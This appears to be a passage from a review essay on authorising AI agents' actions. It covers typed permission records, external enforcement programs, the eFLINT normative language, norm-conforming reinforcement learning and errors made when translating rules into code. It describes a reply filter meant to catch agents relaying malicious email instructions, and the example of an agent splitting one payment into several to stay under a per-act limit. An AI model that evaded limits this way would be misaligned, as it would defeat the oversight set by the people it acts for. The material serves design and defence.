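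Li and colleagues then ran all 32 proposals based on typed records through a separate program, which checked each one against the current record before publishing anything. The program blocked all six unsafe proposals and carried out all 12 eligible requests. This result follows almost directly from the design, since a correct program with a correct record will block whatever the record doesn't authorise. But it confirms that a safe outcome needn't depend on the model understanding who has authority. The program couldn't, however, carry out the four authorised publications that DeepSeek had failed to propose.

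Which software was used mattered less than which facts it checked. Three rival systems originally passed 36, 44 and 28 of 56 tests. All three passed every test after the researchers added the missing checks on who had done the work, which version they had produced and whether their permission still held.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) reports a similar result from November. Xiao built 64 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same task, the same contact details retrieved by an agent and the same proposed reply, but an outside policy allowed the reply in one case and forbade it in the other. Giving the same answer every time scored 64 out of 128, and consulting the policy scored 128. Xiao did not test a language model, and both scores follow from how the pairs were built.

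Xiao's main experiment tested a filter that flags an agent's reply if the wording is too close to an email the agent has retrieved, since close copying can indicate that the agent is passing on a malicious instruction. In some test cases, users had explicitly asked the agent to quote a harmless email or reuse a template. The filter flagged all 123 replies that reproduced the requested text in full. It compared only the texts, so it had no information about what the user had permitted.

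### Authority that depends on history

Knowing who is acting may not settle whether the act is authorised. Gallo (2026), in *Beyond Proof of Possession*, argues that authority belongs to an act within a particular history. Suppose a bookkeeping agent has a key that lets it read and pay invoices. If the treasurer asks it to pay an invoice, the payment is authorised. If a volunteer asks it only to list the invoices and it also pays one, that payment isn't authorised, although the same agent used the same key.

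Gallo's rule for such chains is that authority can shrink from one step to the next but never grow. If C₀ is the set of acts that the original request allowed, and C₁, C₂ and so on are the sets allowed at later steps, then

C₀ ⊇ C₁ ⊇ C₂ ⊇ …

The volunteer's request put only reading in C₀, so no later set can include paying. A check that looks only at the agent and its key receives the same input in both cases, so it must get one of them wrong. The rule also means that if the board made the volunteer treasurer halfway through the task, she would have to start a new request before the agent could pay anything on her authority.

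History can matter even when the same person holds the office before and after. Suppose the board dismisses Ana as treasurer on 1 March and reappoints her on 3 March. A register that lists only the current treasurer would not show the dismissal, which may have cancelled approvals she gave in February. Li and colleagues deal with this by giving each period of permission its own number. When they removed these numbers from their software, it let through six publications that it should have blocked, all after someone had lost a permission and regained it.

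### Ways to supply a status

The simplest method is to paste the rulebook and the minutes into the model's input. This works for any rule that people can write down, but the model has to find the relevant passages and apply them correctly. The pasted text can also go out of date. If the board votes an hour later, the model will still be working from the old minutes.

A live register avoids that problem if the secretary keeps it current and the model consults it before each payment. Santos-Grueiro found that agents often don't check, so it is safer for ordinary software to consult the register and put the answer in the model's input.

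Another option is to write the rules in a formal language, so that a program can work out who has which status. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2026) describes one such language, eFLINT. People write the rules in eFLINT once, and the program applies them to events as they happen, whereas the models in DeonticBench wrote a new program for each case.

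The language has separate terms for facts, acts and duties. An act has conditions that determine whether someone may perform it, and effects that create or end facts, duties or other people's powers. In the main example, three people bid at an auction. A rule makes raising a hand count as placing a bid, and when the auctioneer ends the bidding, the highest bidder acquires a duty to pay. With the same structure, a board vote would end the fact that Ana is treasurer, and the program would report any later approval by her as a violation.

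By default, an act in eFLINT takes effect even if it is a violation. This suits the printing contract, which Ana had the power to sign although the board had forbidden it. But it would also let Ben remove Ana from office, as in Marino and colleagues' model, unless the rule's writer had added that only the board's act ends her term.

eFLINT can also distinguish a false statement from an unknown one. If an author marks the list of treasurers as "open" and the program needs to know whether Hugo is on it, the program stops and asks for the missing fact. If the list is "closed", the program treats anyone not on it as not being treasurer. The open setting is slower but safer when the register may be incomplete.

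Only one of eleven systems that use eFLINT is in regular operation. It is part of a Dutch data-sharing platform, released in October 2025, and it checks transactions against the platform's own rules and parts of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. In April 2026 the rules were 1,543 lines long. The most complex test case that van Binsbergen and colleagues report took less than four seconds, which is fast enough for data-sharing agreements but might be slow for an agent that takes hundreds of small steps.

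The strictest method lets the model propose acts, but another program decides whether they happen. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, review research on such systems. They argue that a program should check permission each time an agent tries to use a tool, instead of once at the start of a task. They also separate identity from authorisation, because confirming that a request came from Ana's account doesn't establish that she is still treasurer. Every act should be traceable to a person who had the authority to delegate it.

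Checking permissions at the moment of action can handle changes made during a task. In 24 live runs, Li and colleagues changed someone's permission while an agent was working. Their software and two other complete versions of the check blocked publication in all 12 runs where the change affected the work and allowed it in all 12 where it didn't.

Their safety proof assumes that every route to publication passes through the check. The association's payment software was already an outside check in a sense, but it let Ben's approvals through because it didn't apply the rule about treasurers. Surapani and colleagues identify another gap, the lack of limits on the combined effect of many acts. An agent that may pay up to 10,000 without the treasurer could split a bill of 30,000 into four payments of 7,500, and each would pass.

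| Method | What the model still has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the input | Find the relevant rules and facts and apply them | The text goes out of date |
| Live record | Look up the current status and apply the rules | It doesn't help if the model never looks |
| Formal rules with a record | Describe acts and facts in the program's terms | Someone has to translate the rules |
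| Outside enforcement | Propose suitable acts | It can block a bad act but can't supply a missing good one |

These methods can be combined. A model that is clearly told Ana's status should make fewer pointless requests, and an enforcement program can catch the ones it still makes. But enforcement alone is not evidence that the model represents status, because the program would block the same payments if a random generator proposed them.

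### Explicit norms and rewards

Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent should have explicit norms instead of learning good conduct from rewards alone. A reinforcement learner normally has to break a rule before a penalty can teach it not to. In their view, it also never forms a general principle, so it can't reason about a norm, weigh it against another or cite it to justify its actions. An agent with an explicit norm could explain, for example, that it paid because it had to pay before leaving.

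They tested this in a simulated supermarket, where their agent first watched another agent's demonstrations. If it saw only one action at a given location, it recorded that action as obligatory. If it saw several, it recorded them all as permitted, and it treated everything else as forbidden. In the task of fetching a basket, it recorded an obligatory action for 278 of 349 locations and only had to learn what to do in the others. It completed the task nearly every time from the start of training, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 attempts. In the full shopping task, an ordinary learner could break more than 50 norms in a single early attempt.

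The agent did learn quickly, but the demonstrations contained much of what it needed. They came from a reinforcement learner that had already trained for 2,500 attempts, with a penalty of 50 for each violation. Someone had therefore programmed the norms into the simulation, and the reinforcement learner had already broken them while learning. The new agent's avoidance of violations also depends on demonstrators that never break a norm and on an environment where every action succeeds.

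The agent also recorded some regularities as explicit norms when they weren't real obligations. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that a step north it recorded as obligatory might simply have been the shortest way to the basket. The agent also inferred from two shopping trips that shoppers must get a basket and must pay. The simulation enforces twelve norms, including one against leaving with unpaid food, but none requires a basket.

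Their point about reasoning and justification is more persuasive, though it applies best to simple agents that store only the expected value of each action. A language model trained partly by reinforcement can state a norm and discuss exceptions to it, whether or not the norm guides its actions. Explicit norms have the practical advantage that people can read and change them. When the board dismisses Ana, the secretary can edit one line of a register, while a model that had learned her authority from rewards would need retraining.

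### Translation and upkeep

Somebody has to know a fact to supply it, so explicit supply can't help with the undetected counterfeit bill. When somebody does know, they still have to put the rule or fact into a form the system can use, which is easy to get wrong. The eFLINT paper's auction example contains a small error of this kind. In the text, Bob must pay 140 because each bid after the first adds 10, but the program sets the increment to 20, so he would owe 180.

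Models can translate some rules into logical formulas. The small model in *PolicyKG* produced well-formed formulas for 351 of the 443 rules it had sorted. Most failures came from long sentences and lists, and the system handled those with a less reliable method. On 200 clauses from leases, the same model missed nearly all the permissions, because leases often express them as "Tenant shall be entitled to" and the model treated "shall" as a sign of obligation.

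The model can also give a property the wrong name, and the resulting rule may look correct but never apply to any record. On 15 rules from the GDPR, the model's property names matched the official vocabulary only once, but they matched 11 times when it had to choose from a list.

A faulty translation of a rule into code can be more dangerous if it runs than if it crashes. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) asked the January 2024 version of GPT-4 to turn four English rules into code. Three of the four results ran but contained a serious mistake. Under one rule, if a manager has to do something, his secretary must write it in his diary, but the code never checked whether the person was a manager. GPT-4 had also written a test for this, and noted correctly in a comment that Dave, who wasn't a manager, would create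 no duty for his secretary. The code produced the duty anyway, and Wiles noticed the contradiction only much later, while preparing the paper.

GPT-4 is now an old model and four rules are a small sample, so these results don't indicate how often current models make such mistakes. They do illustrate why somebody has to check the tests as well as the code. In another part of the project, Wiles wrote tests that reported failures although the rules worked correctly. Such false alarms are annoying but visible, whereas a rule that imposes a duty on the wrong person may go unnoticed for years.

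Even a perfect translation of law into formal rules has to be maintained. The company that maintains the Dutch platform's rules keeps extending and revising them. When a law changes, old records may no longer fit the new categories, and van Binsbergen and colleagues haven't yet shown how eFLINT would convert them. eFLINT also isn't user-friendly enough for lawyers without software experience, so they need programmers to help them change the rules.

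### Terms that need judgement

Some rules are hard to translate because they are deliberately vague. The GDPR, for example, requires some actions without "undue delay" but doesn't give a number of days. In eFLINT, a more specific document can fill such a gap. In one experiment, a group of medical organisations used its own data agreement to specify terms that the GDPR leaves open.

A fixed limit of 72 hours makes the rule easier to apply, but somebody with the authority to do so has to choose the details, and the limit will give the wrong answer in some cases that a sensible official would have excused. Someone also has to decide how the facts fit the rule. Before a program can apply a rule about employees, for example, someone has to decide whether a particular volunteer counts as one, and the parties may disagree about that in court. Formal rules can make only the steps after such a decision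 exact.

### Who authorises the rules?

An organisation could save money by having a model translate a policy into the program that will later restrict the model. If the model misreads a permission, the program will contain the same mistake and approve actions it should block. The program's agreement with the model is then no evidence that either is right.

A model could draft permissions, provided that somebody else compares them with the original policy and has the authority to adopt or reject them. Similarly, a clerk may draft a board's resolution, which binds people only once the board has adopted it. eFLINT systems can also restrict who may create an authorisation, so that an agent can't grant one to itself, but that restriction is itself a rule that the agent must not be able to rewrite.

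Similarly, a record can't establish its own authority. Suppose one register names Hugo as treasurer and another names Ben, and each contains the sentence "This is the official register." The secretary keeps the first, and Ben forged the second. The sentence can't help a model choose between them, because it appears in both. A digital signature might help, but only if the model already has reliable information about which key belongs to the secretary and who is in charge of the register. That information is also about status, and it needs a source.

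Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their guarantee assumes that the records of work and permission are trustworthy, which their software doesn't establish. Another record could be used to verify the register, but that record would need verifying too. This is the regress Smith raised about rules, and it stops only where people accept a source without further proof. A new clerk at the association would face the same problem and would probably ask a few colleagues which register they use.
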